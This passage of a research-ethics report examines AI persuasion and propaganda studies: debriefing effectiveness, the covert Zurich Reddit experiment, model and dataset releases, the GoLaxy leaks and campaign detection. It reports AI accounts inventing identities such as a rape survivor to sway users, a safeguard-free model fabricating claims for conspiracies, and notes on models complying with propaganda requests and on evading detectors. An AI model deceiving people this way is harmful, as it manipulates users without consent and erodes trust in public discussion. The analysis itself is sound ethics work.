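If the debriefing notice removed 90 percent of the effect, between 300 and 400 additional agreements remained, and if it removed half, between 1,600 and 1,900 did. Goldstein and colleagues report agreement before the notice but not after it, so evidence on how well debriefing works has to come from other experiments.

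### Whether debriefing undoes the effect

The most worrying results are in Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*. They repeated two well-known experiments on misinformation, about COVID-19 vaccines and elections, with 1,827 people recruited through Lucid, the company Goldstein and colleagues used. One group saw the misinformation and then answered questions. Another saw it and received a standard debriefing before answering. A control group saw unrelated material.

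Among people who had seen the misinformation, vaccine hesitancy was 14.3 percentage points higher than in the control group for those who had not yet been debriefed, and 8.4 points higher for those who had. The 5.9-point difference would mean that the debriefing removed about 41 percent of the effect, but it was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with a debriefing that did nothing or one that removed nearly all of the effect. Even after the debriefing, people who had seen the misinformation were significantly more hesitant than people who had never seen it.

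In the election experiment, the misinformation had no clear effect on the whole sample, but debriefing failed on several measures among Republicans. The standard debriefing worked more consistently in another experiment, which used harmless myths such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres. Clayton and colleagues suggest that people seldom have strong prior beliefs about such things.

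If the notice in the GPT-3 experiment removed 41 percent of the effect, about 1,800 to 2,200 agreements remained. The notice may have removed more, because few Americans have firm views on Syrian oil. But it was a general notice, and *Debriefing works* (Greene and Murphy, 2023) cites research showing that a general debriefing is typically not enough and that researchers need to refute the particular falsehood. The paper also cites a review in which less than a quarter of recent papers on misinformation reported doing so.

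Clayton and colleagues then designed a stronger debriefing. Immediately after answering the questions, participants read a detailed fact-check and had to tick a box affirming that they had seen false information for research purposes. In two experiments with 4,772 people in total, this improved the accuracy of their beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debriefing had no discernible effect. The result is encouraging, but people who have just had to affirm that a claim is false may feel obliged to answer consistently a moment later. The researchers want follow-up studies on whether the change is sincere and lasting.

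Fact-checks also can't settle debatable claims, such as some of the theses in the GPT-3 experiment. Researchers can't honestly require participants to affirm that a debatable claim is false. They can only explain who wrote the article, why, and what it left out.

Greene and Murphy did check what effects remained after a delay. In May 2020, readers of an Irish news site saw two of four invented stories about COVID-19. One story linked the designers of the national contact-tracing app to Cambridge Analytica, a firm notorious for misusing personal data. The debriefing showed participants each false story again and explained what was wrong with it. A week later, 1,547 of them answered questions about all four stories.

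The share of false stories that participants claimed to remember from the news had fallen from 12 to 7.25 percent, and their average rating of the stories' truthfulness had fallen from 29 to 21 out of 100. Participants found the stories they had seen before slightly less believable than new ones, which suggests that the debriefing left little false belief, but they were more likely to claim to remember them. The app story was especially hard to correct. Even after a second debriefing, about 22 percent of participants believed it.

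The researchers debriefed every group because they did not want to leave anyone misinformed during a pandemic. Without a comparison group that was not debriefed, they could not rule out that some of the decline was ordinary forgetting. The people who returned may also have been more attentive than the roughly 2,700 who completed the first part but did not return.

Memory seems harder to correct than belief. *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* describes an experiment in which 20 people watched video clips doctored to show them doing things they had not done. Debriefing undid the effect on what they believed but only part of the effect on what they seemed to remember. Belief matters more for propaganda, though a half-remembered story might seem familiar when people encounter it again.

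*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test. In it, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model that researchers had instructed to argue either for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory.

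The researchers then told the people in this group that the AI might have used fabricated information. A fresh copy of the model read the conversation and went through the false claims in it with them one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to almost six points below where it had started. With the standard version of GPT-4o, belief ended about three points below its starting level.

This is the strongest evidence that researchers can reverse the effect of a persuasive falsehood, but they measured the reversal immediately after the correction. Psychologists have found a "sleeper effect", in which people remember a claim after forgetting the correction. The first conversation also raised belief in conspiracy theories that nobody had mentioned, but the final question covered only the theory that participants had discussed.

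Even a perfect debriefing reaches only the participants who stay long enough to see it. Someone who reads the article and then closes the browser misses the debriefing, and may not appear in the results either.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

People in the experiments above at least knew that they were taking part in research. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich had AI accounts argue with users of ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum with almost four million members. The users did not know they were part of an experiment. On ChangeMyView, users award a "delta" to replies they find convincing.

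The researchers describe the experiment in a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They randomly assigned each new post one of three kinds of reply. For the first, the model received only the post. For the second, it also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from what the person had written on Reddit. The third came from a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts and analysed the 478 whose authors had not deleted them.

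| Kind of reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Tailored to the author | 18% |
| Based on the post alone | 17% |
| Fine-tuned on successful comments | 9% |
| Human comments, for comparison | 3% |

According to the draft, the models far outperformed humans. That comparison is weak because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human commenters, and anyone could reply on the forum, including people who made little effort. The comparison between the first two rows is sounder, and its result matches earlier findings that tailoring adds little.

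The AI accounts also lied about who they were. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes comments by accounts that posed as a survivor of statutory rape, a worker at a domestic violence shelter, and a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43 percent claimed a social, professional or personal identity, and 65 percent appealed to personal experience. A researcher reviewed every comment before it was posted, so a person evidently approved these claims. The false identities also make the results harder to interpret, because a human commenter willing to invent a trauma might earn more deltas too.

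### What the ethics committee had advised

The draft states that the university's ethics committee approved the study, but the university gave a more complicated account, reported in Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). It said a faculty committee reviewed the study in April 2024 as one of four in a project on reducing political polarisation. The committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

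ChangeMyView bans undisclosed AI comments, so the researchers could not have followed the last piece of advice without changing the design. But the committee's opinions were not legally binding. The university told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the lead researcher began the experiment only after leaving in September 2024, and that it therefore considered the researchers responsible, not the university.

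The researchers informed the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. More than a month of argument followed, according to a press commentary in the AI Incident Database, and on 26 April the moderators told the community about the experiment. They had already complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but said it had no power to block publication. The university also argued that the study had yielded important insights, that the risks were minimal, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

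Reddit reacted more strongly. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit was also preparing legal demands against the university and the researchers. A spokesperson told Research Live that Reddit had since improved its automated detection of such accounts (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

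Within days, the university announced that the researchers had decided not to publish. It promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments. The researchers withdrew public access to their draft and issued what they called a "full and deeply felt apology". They have remained anonymous.

The results remained available, however. Retraction Watch had kept a copy of the draft, and Reddit allowed the moderators to release the AI accounts' comments, which let Jaidka and Ahmed study them.

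### The researchers' defence and the objections

The researchers argued that they needed to study how AI persuades people in real life, and that telling users about the AI would have made the study impossible. Experiments with paid volunteers do leave that question unanswered. They also pointed out that people come to ChangeMyView to hear arguments against their own views, and that none of the comments advocated harmful positions.

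Researchers in this field often withhold some information from participants. Greene and Murphy, for example, did not tell their participants at first that the study was about misinformation. But those people had agreed to be in a study, and could refuse or leave.

*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions under which an American review board can waive consent: the study involves no more than minimal risk, the waiver does not harm participants' rights and welfare, the research would be impracticable otherwise, and participants receive further information afterwards where appropriate. These rules did not bind the researchers in Zurich, but they help show the weakness of a defence that concentrates on impracticability. Guessing strangers' ethnicity and politics from their posts is hard to reconcile with their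 rights, and Zurich's data protection commissioner voiced concern about it. 404 Media found that the instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

The disclosure afterwards was also incomplete. The researchers told the moderators, who told the forum, so a user who had stopped visiting might never learn that the rape survivor who had replied to them was fictional.

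Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was more concerned about the forum itself. People who suspect they are arguing with a bot may stop taking part in good faith, and individual consent would not prevent that damage, because it also affects members who never met one of the accounts. The moderators made a similar argument against publication, warning in a statement quoted in BroBible's *Researchers Facing Possible Legal Action After Performing Unauthorized AI Experiment* that publishing the study would encourage further intrusions.

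Dominique Sprumont, who heads a research ethics commission in the Swiss canton of Vaud, also doubted the study's scientific quality and told Swissinfo that "bad science is bad ethics". The flawed comparison with human commenters partly supports his view, because the importance of a question can't justify deceiving people in a study that can't answer it.

Nobody appears to have measured how much harm the experiment did to individuals or to the forum's members as a group. It was probably less likely than the GPT-3 experiment to leave people with false beliefs about world affairs, since many of its comments were about ordinary questions such as teachers' pay. The main wrong was that people could not choose whether to take part, which a better debriefing would not have fixed.

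### Safer designs and what they lose

Sen and colleagues compare propaganda experiments with medical challenge trials, in which doctors infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine. The doctors must use the lowest dose that works, protect third parties, and show that no safer method would answer the question. The closest equivalent of a dose in a propaganda experiment is the number of people who read the material.

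A team that only wants to know whether a new model can write persuasive propaganda could often expose far fewer people than the GPT-3 experiment did. With about 100 readers and 100 people in a control group, researchers have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as GPT-3's 19 points. To detect the four-point difference between GPT-3's articles and the original propaganda, they need about 2,500 readers of each. Most of the exposure in the GPT-3 experiment therefore served to make finer comparisons, which were the point of the study.

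Testing persuasion on harmless topics avoids most of the risk. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people and language models tried to influence participants' answers to quiz questions. Afterwards, the researchers told participants the correct answers and whether a person or an AI had tried to persuade them. But nobody's political identity depends on a quiz answer, so the results may not apply to vaccines or elections. They may apply better to covert foreign propaganda, because readers often know as little about its subjects as they do about quiz questions.

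Researchers could also restrict the model to true claims. Costello and colleagues tested this by telling standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The share of its claims that were false when it argued for a conspiracy theory fell from 22.8 to 5.9 percent, and its effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. In about 15 percent of these conversations, it did not argue for the theory at all. A study under this rule would underestimate what a propagandist willing to lie can achieve.

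The rule doesn't make an experiment harmless either. About nine in ten of the theories were false, and belief in them still rose, because a model can select true facts that point to a false conclusion. The conclusion also has to be true, or at least defensible, as it was when Bai and colleagues tested policy arguments. Such an experiment can measure how well a writing method works, but not whether people would believe a fabricated atrocity story.

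Closed test platforms let researchers conceal some information and still get participants' consent. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with debaters and canvassers without revealing who was human, but everyone had agreed to take part, and an Oxford ethics committee and a board at the UK AI Security Institute had approved the research. Such a platform can't reproduce a community in which people have reputations, come and go as they like, and may ignore a reply.

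According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of discussions from the forum ChangeMyView. The people who wrote the posts never saw the models' replies, so this method can't show whether the replies would have changed their minds.

Telling users that an account is an AI may compromise an experiment less than the Zurich researchers assumed. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) found in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* that their bot had this effect even when users knew it was an AI. This fits the finding that AI labels do little to weaken written arguments. But a labelled account could hardly pose as a rape survivor, so an experiment that discloses its bots can't measure how much false identities add to persuasion.

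Researchers can protect third parties by measuring intentions instead of actions. To avoid having participants publish conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues asked them to write a mock post and say how likely they would be to share it. In this part of the study, models that argued for a theory greatly increased belief in it, but the share of people willing to post in its favour rose by less than nine percentage points. People misled by an experiment may therefore spread less of the falsehood than one might fear, if they behave as they say they would.

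Testing articles on simulated readers doesn't leave anyone believing something false. Simulated readers predict persuasion too inaccurately to replace people, but a team could use them to reduce the number of articles it tests on people. The team should then show the remaining articles to a small group of consenting readers, debrief each reader with a specific correction, and ask about their beliefs right afterward and again a week later to see whether the correction's effect lasts.

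## When texts, models or methods are released

A debriefing can correct what participants believe, but it does nothing about what a study leaves behind. Researchers publish texts, datasets, models and findings so that others can check their work, and propagandists can read and download the same things. How much this matters depends on marginal uplift, which is what a release adds to what a malicious actor could already do:

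marginal uplift = what the actor can do with the release − what the same actor could do without it

How much a release helps propagandists depends on who they are. Instructions for writing propaganda with a language model might be no help to a Russian agency that has used such models for years, but a lot of help to a small extremist group that has never tried one. A persuasive text also adds nothing to what they can do if a free model can write an equally persuasive one in a minute.

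### Articles and datasets

Goldstein and colleagues published the articles from the GPT-3 experiment in a supplement, with a full account of how they generated them. They put the survey data and their analysis code in a public archive, the Harvard Dataverse.

The articles are of little use to a propagandist. Six came from real campaigns and had already circulated, and the rest argue for the same six theses, on subjects in the news in 2021 or earlier. If the articles stay online, they could end up in a model's training data, as Chinese state media has, but a few dozen articles would make no difference among millions of documents.

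The articles are more useful to other researchers. Anyone can now compare the originals with the thesis statements to check whether the team identified each article's main point correctly. With the survey data, a sceptic could also leave out the theses that may be true and recalculate the results, without showing propaganda to more people.

Williams and colleagues released the harmful requests from their audit so that others could test newer models with them. The requests contain no tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, and someone who wants a false story about a polling date could write a similar request unaided. Publishing them may damage the test more than it harms the public, because a developer could train a model to refuse these particular requests and so make it look safer than it is.

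Jose and colleagues were more cautious with the dataset they used for fine-tuning, which they offer on request for research and development only. They used it to make a model favour ordinary articles over propaganda, but someone else could use it to do the reverse. That person would gain little, since GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 already wrote propaganda on request without extra training.

The restriction also protects less than it appears to, because a determined reader could recreate much of the dataset without asking for it. Jose and colleagues printed their prompts in an appendix for reproducibility, and the human-written propaganda in the dataset comes from a public collection.

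Jose and colleagues argue in their ethics section that the study "may only be marginally helpful" to malicious actors because the experiment was easy to carry out. This argument is reasonable for writing articles, but they also reported which commercial models refused their request and which complied. That could save a beginner some trial and error. Developers need the same information to improve their safeguards, at least for models that run on their own servers.

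### The staged release of GPT-2

A model could be more useful to a propagandist than a set of articles because it can write about any subject. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, but held back the full version out of concern that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse. It released a small version immediately and larger ones in May and August, so that it and outside researchers could look for misuse before each larger release.

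In August, two recent computer science graduates published a replica of the full GPT-2 model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This could mean that the delay had worked, that GPT-2 was not much use to propagandists, or that misuse had gone unnoticed.

If readers' ratings are a good guide, a propagandist with the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI released in May would have lost little by waiting for the full version. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Kreps and others, who had three versions of GPT-2 write news articles. The best articles from the full model scored 6.93 on an index of credibility, about 4 percent higher than the 6.65 for the May version.

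The delay did give researchers time to run tests like this one, and it gave OpenAI time to prepare a detector, which it released with the full model. OpenAI reported that the detector recognised about 95 percent of the full model's output.

### The public release of GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, released a much more provocative model without any such delay. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model, on several years of posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racism and misinformation. He then had the resulting model, GPT-4chan, post on the same board without telling users. It posted more than 30,000 comments, according to Washington Monthly's *AI Can Make You Believe Russian Propaganda* (2023).

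Kilcher put the model on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face first restricted downloads and then blocked them. Several hundred researchers signed a statement condemning what Kilcher had done. Kilcher described the bot as a prank.

GPT-J and the collection of 4chan posts were already public, so a skilled person with suitable hardware could have built the same model. The release mainly saved others that work. It could also have helped people who train filters for hateful text, but they could have requested a copy instead. Blocking downloads did not affect copies people had already saved.

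GPT-4chan and GPT-2 are only rough parallels to simulated state propaganda, because GPT-4chan imitated the users of a forum and had no government behind it, and GPT-2 was a general-purpose model. A more sensitive release would be a model that has learned from experiments what changes people's minds. Hackenburg and colleagues used such a model to choose a chatbot's replies, and this made small open-weight models more persuasive.

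A propagandist can download a small language model but would struggle to repeat an experiment with tens of thousands of paid participants. Publishing the model that chooses the replies would therefore give propagandists the hardest part to obtain. By contrast, Jose and colleagues could release their fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 with little risk, because it writes less propaganda than the original.

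### Complete systems

For ethical reasons, Jose and colleagues did not build a complete system that could plan a campaign and publish its own texts. Olejnik automated the writing and scoring of political replies, but never connected the models to a live platform. Olejnik concludes that small models are already capable enough for automated campaigns, and that the remaining obstacle is combining the parts.

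If this is right, a finished system would remove the main obstacle, and releasing it would be riskier than releasing any single part. The risk would be greatest if the system also ran accounts and distributed posts, since many AI-written articles fail because few people read them. Researchers can study coordination on a simulated platform, as in *IO Factory*, and leave out the software that would connect the agents to a real one.

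### Knowledge of what persuades

Findings are easier to reuse than any file. Someone who reads that tailoring a message rarely makes it more persuasive can apply this to any model they have, in any language, and will still know it if the paper is withdrawn. The Zurich researchers decided not to publish their Reddit experiment, but its results remained available.

In that sense, knowledge is the most reusable product of this research, but it goes out of date. Instructing models to concentrate on facts made them more persuasive in the British experiments but later made GPT-5 less persuasive. Most findings are also averages for one country, usually the United States, and may not apply to a propagandist's intended audience.

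Propagandists can also learn what works by running their own tests. Alex Stamos, one of the researchers behind the GPT-3 experiment and a former head of security at Facebook, told Washington Monthly that a campaign could have a model write 1,000 advertisements, test them on as many as 100 groups of people and see which ones people respond to. Propagandists who do this learn about their actual target audience without needing an ethics committee's permission. Defenders can't run such tests on the public, so they depend more on published research than propagandists do, which is probably the best argument for publishing the findings.

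Some of that research is addressed to defenders. A September 2024 policy brief by Goldstein and colleagues urged governments, civil society groups and social media platforms to recognise the risk of cheap, persuasive propaganda, and called for more research on how to reduce that risk.

Withholding the exact prompts behind a published finding would make the method harder to copy, but it would also make the result harder to interpret. For example, no one could explain why GPT-4o complied much more often in one audit than in another without knowing what the researchers had asked for. One compromise is to describe the prompts in general terms and give the exact wording to researchers who can show why they need it.

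### Whether propagandists already knew

Goldstein and colleagues defend publishing their work mainly by arguing that propagandists are probably well aware of what language models can do. They point out that propagandists have historically been quick to adopt new technology, and conclude that the benefit to society of assessing the risk outweighs the possibility of giving propagandists new ideas.

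DC Weekly seems to support them because its operators began using a language model five months before the journal article appeared, but the findings were already public when the operators began. *Can AI Write Persuasive Propaganda?* (2023), the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's announcement of a seminar on 11 April 2023, summarises the main results, including the benefit of editing prompts and selecting articles. Washington Monthly reported the findings in June.

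| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and warns of misleading news articles |
| About 2020 | A Chinese state laboratory presents a propaganda system that generates text |
| December 2021 | Goldstein and colleagues survey readers of GPT-3's articles |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT to the public |
| 11 April 2023 | The Stanford team presents its findings at a seminar |
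| 20 September 2023 | DC Weekly begins using an OpenAI model |
| 20 February 2024 | The journal article appears |

The operators of DC Weekly could therefore have known about the experiment when they made the switch. Nothing shows that they did, and the popularity of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the switch. They also used their model differently, to rewrite other outlets' news instead of writing new articles. So the DC Weekly case neither confirms nor refutes the argument.

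The Chinese laboratory is much better evidence. Its staff were using AI to write propaganda about a year before the Stanford survey, so they can't have taken the idea from its results. This shows that at least one well-funded state institution already knew what it wanted from the technology.

### Who might still learn something

Olejnik argues that small organisations and even individuals can now run operations that once needed a well-resourced team. A paper that shows which approach works could help them, even if an intelligence agency would learn nothing new from it.

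Details from separate papers can also add up. Suppose a beginner needs 100 hours to prepare a campaign, and each of five papers reduces the remaining time by 10 percent. With all five, the beginner needs about 59 hours (100 × 0.9⁵). Each team could honestly say that its paper helped only a little, although together the papers saved about 41 hours. Ethics committees that review one paper at a time could easily miss the combined effect.

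Cheap local models have increased the number of people who can act on what they read. When Goldstein and colleagues ran their survey, GPT-3 was available only through OpenAI. The 2023 seminar announcement still warned of what propagandists could do if they got access to similar models. By 2025, Olejnik could run small models on ordinary computers, and none of them refused to write any of the political replies.

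But local models also weaken the case for secrecy, because someone who can run one at home can privately try different prompts and find many of the same methods without reading any papers. Withholding a method is most worthwhile if discovering it took rare data or a large experiment.

### The research origins of GoLaxy

The Chinese laboratory's presentation is among the papers leaked from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that sells software for monitoring and influencing public opinion. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University (not the Goldstein of the GPT-3 experiment) received a link to the 399 pages. A *New York Times* report in the AI Incident Database attributes the leak to an apparently disgruntled employee.

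Defense One (2025) reports that GoLaxy was founded in 2010 by an institute affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main state research organisation. Ohlberg (2026) found in *Outsourcing Influence* that GoLaxy was advertising a system for monitoring public opinion as early as 2009, so the product may be older than the company. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) shows that the Academy's Institute of Computing Technology still holds 20 percent of the shares through its investment arm. The chairman is a long-time researcher at the Academy.

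The presentation is a script for a talk to the Academy's leaders by a member of one of the institute's laboratories. It has no date, but it describes Hong Kong's national security law of June 2020 as recent. The speaker reports that the institute has made "intelligent propaganda" one of its eight priorities and assigned more than 50 people to it, without dedicated national funding.

Their system, called GoPro, tracks political events abroad and identifies people to target. The speaker says that among 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users, it picked out more than 3,000 key people in the debate over the security law. It also helps staff write and reword texts, and spreads them through several hundred automated accounts that pose as people on Twitter, Facebook and Telegram.

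In another version of the talk, the speaker attributes the work to GoLaxy's team and says that the Ministry of State Security, military units and other state bodies already use parts of the system. Both talks end by asking for more support, so the speakers had a reason to exaggerate. GoLaxy denies being affiliated with government agencies or providing technical support for Beijing's activities in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Its denial is hard to reconcile with the ownership records and with a design document in which the laboratory supplies the servers for part of the system and the company the security software.

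Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China’s Surveillance Moves Overseas*, consider this route typical. The Academy trains people and develops technology, then creates companies that turn the research into products and sell them to the state. Several American surveillance and propaganda firms also began as academic projects, according to an account quoted by Schneier (2025) in *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies*.

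The GoLaxy case shows that a research institute can produce a propaganda system. It does not show that a propagandist has reused a defensive study, because the laboratory designed GoPro for campaigns from the start. The system may also have been less effective than the leaked papers imply. Ohlberg reports that the fake accounts identified in the papers are at an early stage of development, and that fully autonomous systems still seem to be mostly in testing.

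Other known campaigns don't establish such reuse either. DC Weekly, Storm-1516 and the Iranian state institutions all appear to have used general-purpose models. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that Chinese propagandists used ChatGPT to write social media posts, as well as performance reviews for their bosses. Even GoLaxy, which had its own text generator by about 2020, now says it uses DeepSeek's technology. General-purpose models improve so quickly that an old research generator is of little use.

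Reuse of a method would be much harder to detect than reuse of a model, because a propagandist who copies an idea from a journal article leaves no trace of where it came from. The lack of documented cases is therefore stronger evidence that propagandists have not reused models and datasets than that they have not reused methods.

### Restricting models or detecting campaigns

Olejnik argues that defence should move from restricting access to models towards detecting campaigns. Capable small models are already public, so new restrictions on the leading ones would not stop people from writing propaganda. Olejnik wants investigators to look for accounts that behave too consistently or act together, and to disrupt the infrastructure behind them. Goldstein and colleagues likewise recommend research on detecting fake accounts, which works whether a person or a machine wrote the posts.

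This is convincing for articles and short posts. But Olejnik also assumes that covert operators will avoid models that run on a company's servers, because the company could discover them. Olejnik wrote in 2025 that no confirmed state actor had yet been observed running a significant operation in this way. DC Weekly had already done something close to it in 2023, and Anthropic later found Iranian state institutions using Claude for propaganda. Many operators evidently accept the risk of discovery to use a better or more convenient model. As long as they do, companies can detect campaigns in their own records and close the accounts.

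Publishing detection methods also carries a risk, because operators can try to remove the signs that researchers use to recognise automated accounts. Olejnik implies this by urging defenders to use these signs "while they remain detectable". Investigators could share the most useful signs with platforms before publishing them, but others would then have to wait to check whether the method wrongly identifies real people as automated.

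### How well safeguards work

The separate board that considered the GPT-3 experiment's risks to society was an unusual and useful safeguard. Under US federal rules on research with human participants, ordinary review boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A study like Olejnik's has no participants, so an ordinary board might never review it, even though its methods could be easier to reuse than those of a survey.

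Giving access on request lets researchers find out who wants their material and why, but any recipient can leak it. In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for it. Washington Monthly notes that it soon appeared on 4chan, and anyone could then download it. Researchers can reduce this risk by keeping a sensitive model on their own servers, where others can test it by sending questions but can't download it. The owners can also record its use.

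Releasing a detector alongside a model helps for a while. OpenAI's detector recognised text from GPT-2, but propagandists soon had better models. In 2023 Shelby Grossman, another member of the Stanford team, told Washington Monthly that there was no good way to detect AI-written propaganda from sophisticated actors. Such actors could also run their text through a public detector and revise it until it passed.

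If machine-written text were rare, even an accurate detector would be wrong about many of the articles it flagged. Suppose a model wrote 100 of 10,000 articles, and a detector flags 95 percent of those and 5 percent of the human-written ones. It would flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 human-written ones, so only 16 percent of the flagged articles would be machine-written. A platform could use such a detector to choose articles for closer inspection, but not to remove them automatically.

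### Rules that apply to publication

Scientific conferences have started to ask about misuse. NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning, has authors complete a checklist that covers their safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. This makes researchers consider the problem, but they largely assess themselves, usually after finishing the work.

AI companies' terms apply before release, when researchers generate the text. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the use of their models for covert influence operations, and Meta's terms for Llama prohibit creating disinformation. Researchers need to check beforehand whether the terms allow them to generate propaganda for a study, because the company may suspend their account for a violation. A company is unlikely to notice a violation if researchers use a downloaded model.

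The EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The exemption should cover many laboratory simulations, but it doesn't protect a person who uses a released research model in a campaign. That person could violate the Act's ban on manipulative AI that causes significant harm, or its requirement to tell people when they are dealing with an AI.

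Olejnik thinks the Act would require companies to label AI-operated accounts clearly, but that this requirement did not apply to the persona study because none of its accounts went online. Olejnik also expects hostile actors to ignore it. The Act therefore mainly regulates how people use AI systems, and leaves researchers to decide whether to print a prompt in an appendix.
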